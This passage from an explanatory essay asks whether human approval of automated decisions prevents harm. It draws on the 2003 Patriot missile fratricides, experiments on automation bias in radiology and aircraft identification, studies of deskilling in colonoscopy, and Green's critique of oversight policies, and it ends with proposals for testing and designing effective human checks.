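In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly. It received no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment for replying, with no warning to the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired at the aircraft.

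According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

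A minute was long enough for the crew to decide to fire, but they had no good way to find out in that time what they were firing at.

Commanders then added another human check. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. This check failed in April, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18.

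Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all taken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Extra reviewers help much less if they are all likely to make the same mistake. Suppose that each of three people would miss one false alarm in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability

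0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than one time in a hundred. If they are all looking at the same false track, the probability may stay close to one in five.

The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed both accidents partly on a mismatch between the Patriot's design and the conditions of the war. The largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of its alarms would then be wrong, and a crew trained to trust the system would have little idea of this.

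The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. A stricter approval rule alone could have made the Patriot useless. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that units often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is coming, but Iraq fired no more of them after the order.

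Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at spending hours watching for something that almost never happens. When it does, they first have to work out what is going on, which takes longer if the machine has been doing the work. The Boeing test pilot who responded too slowly in the simulator may have had similar trouble.

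Policy already required "positive human control" of the Patriot, but Hawley says officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

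### Reading scans with a wrong answer on the screen

Medical experiments can measure automation bias more precisely, because researchers can plant errors and count how many people catch them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

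Radiologists put about 80% of the mammograms in the right category when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the very experienced. This comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without suggestions. The categories are also fairly narrow, and some of the mistakes wouldn't have changed a patient's treatment. Even so, experience helped a good deal, but very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms when the suggestions were wrong.

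An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead the people checking its work as much as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at the cancers. A supervisor who waits for a machine to report its own faults could similarly miss those it doesn't report.

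Very experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false alarms than inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), an experiment in which nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. However, there were only 30 readings per group.

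Warning people that an AI is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had given them this warning. This is a problem for the part of the EU's Article 14 that relies on overseers staying aware of their tendency to trust the AI. Human approval can also increase confidence in a decision without more scrutiny. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating and changed only their confidence in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

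Even a weak check can be worth its cost when a life is at stake. If the reviewer caught only one error in five, roughly the rate of Dratsch's least experienced radiologists, the two-dollar check in the earlier example would be worth its cost for losses above $100,000 instead of $25,000. That is still far below any usual value for a life. But the reviewer would miss four-fifths of the lethal errors, so a regulator would be badly wrong to count on the check to make the machine safe.

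### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI, described as either thoroughly tested or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those who knew the most were better calibrated.

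In 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

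Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they can't prove it, because the public took the test three years earlier and the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft in practice (77% correct, compared with 52%). The result also comes from cadets, not from tired officers at the end of a night shift.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included many in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

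The experiment's design may help explain why so few people followed bad advice. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. The radiologists and the Patriot crew, however, saw the machine's classification while they were deciding. Most approval screens would also show the machine's answer before the person decides, with a proposed dose or target next to a button marked "approve".

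### Losing the skill to step in

A supervisor may also lose the ability to do the machine's job. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported signs of this among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it in the three months after.

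The study is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the before and after groups differed, and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

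| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had the AI. Some loss of skill is still possible, since the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six endoscopists, even reports that training with AI improved trainees' later work.

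In all these studies, the doctors kept handling the instrument and looking at the pictures themselves. A surgeon who only watches a robot cut would get much less practice. Hawley reports that pilots who rely too heavily on automatic flight controls lose basic skills, and their experience is probably a better guide than these studies to what would happen to that surgeon. A hospital could have surgeons do some operations by hand to stay in practice, but if the robot were safer, the patients in those operations would face greater risk.

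### Whether the team beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (a small effect) than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

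Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, a human check could become harmful as machines improve, even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. A rule based only on severity wouldn't account for this change.

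But these experiments mostly measured overall performance, while a severity-based limit is meant to prevent the worst errors. In a hypothetical example, an infusion pump working alone makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 doses, two of them lethal. With a nurse approving each dose, there are 30 mistakes, because she sometimes rejects a good dose, but none is lethal. The pump is more accurate alone, but patients would have good reason to want the nurse's approval. To know whether approval prevents severe harm, researchers need to count severe errors separately, which is difficult because they are rare.

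Participants in the pooled experiments also had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers reporting those experiments and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the team tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse, by 0.31. The first result is uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

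If feedback matters this much, human review is poorly suited to decisions that could cause severe harm. A nurse who approves thousands of doses may never learn that one of them was wrong, and a Patriot crew may serve for years without seeing a real missile. A severity-based limit would require human judgement on the decisions people learn least from, unless someone creates practice cases for the reviewers.

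### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the software governments use to make decisions. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, he says, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the person assigned to oversee them.

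The F/A-18 case fits Green's argument well, though he wasn't writing about weapons. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand would also have left the misleading launch procedure in place.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, give evidence that any human check works, and get approval after public review. For an infusion pump, the hospital would have to show beforehand that nurses catch wrong doses, not just promise that a nurse would be there.

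A weak human check is better than none if the hospital would have used the pump anyway, because even an inattentive nurse will prevent some deaths. But if the hospital bought the pump only because a nurse would approve each dose, the requirement may have put patients in more danger. Green's objection is therefore strongest against laws that allow a dangerous machine to be used only with human approval but don't require that approval to be tested.

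### Making the check work

A better interface could have prevented the F/A-18 shooting. Preparing a launcher and permitting it to fire should require separate controls. Reviewers could also have to enter their own answer before they see the machine's, as in the aircraft experiment. That takes longer, so it makes sense for a few important decisions but would be impractical for the 288 adjustments an insulin pump makes in a day.

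The timing of a human check also matters. Hawley complains that operators had few chances to influence an engagement when the Patriot was in automatic mode. A person can often contribute more by setting limits before the action starts, when there is time to think, as when a captain checks for airliners before switching a gun to automatic.

Supervisors need practice with cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley recommends training on hard cases instead of drills, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can also reduce automation bias. That seems reasonable if users have the time and information to decide differently from the system, since otherwise accountability only determines whom to blame.

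Limits built into a machine, such as a pump's small reservoir or a robot arm's weak motor, don't depend on anyone's attention. For the Patriot, the Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. If the Patriot had been unable to fire into such a corridor, the Tornado might have survived, even with a broken transponder and a Patriot crew who trusted the computer. But an enemy who learned of the corridor could use it too.

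Sectors differ in how many of these conditions they already meet. Radiologists have long training, and they often learn from biopsies whether they were right. Chemists usually have time to wait and can measure a mixture for themselves. But the OSHA laboratory standard requires training in chemical hazards, not in supervising software, and there may be nobody watching at night. Armed forces vary widely from unit to unit. Hawley counts nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers among the organisations that stay reliable under pressure, but not the Army's Patriot units.

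Under a severity-based limit, the regulator would have to specify how good the person approving an action must be at catching errors, as well as requiring the approval. It could demand more where the harm is worse. Two hospitals with the same pump might then get different limits because one has better-trained nurses or fewer alarms. Under a sector-based limit, a sector can misjudge how well its own people catch errors. The Army was confident in its Patriot crews before the war, and an outside test might have made it less confident.

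Such a test is much easier than proving that a machine is safe enough to act alone, which took about 15 million acts without a death in the earlier example. By the same 3/*p* rule, if a hospital plants 60 wrong doses in a simulator and its nurses catch them all, it can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty. The planted errors have to resemble the pump's real ones, and the nurses mustn't know when to expect them. If the nurses approve 40 of the 60, the hospital would do better to spend its money on a smaller reservoir.
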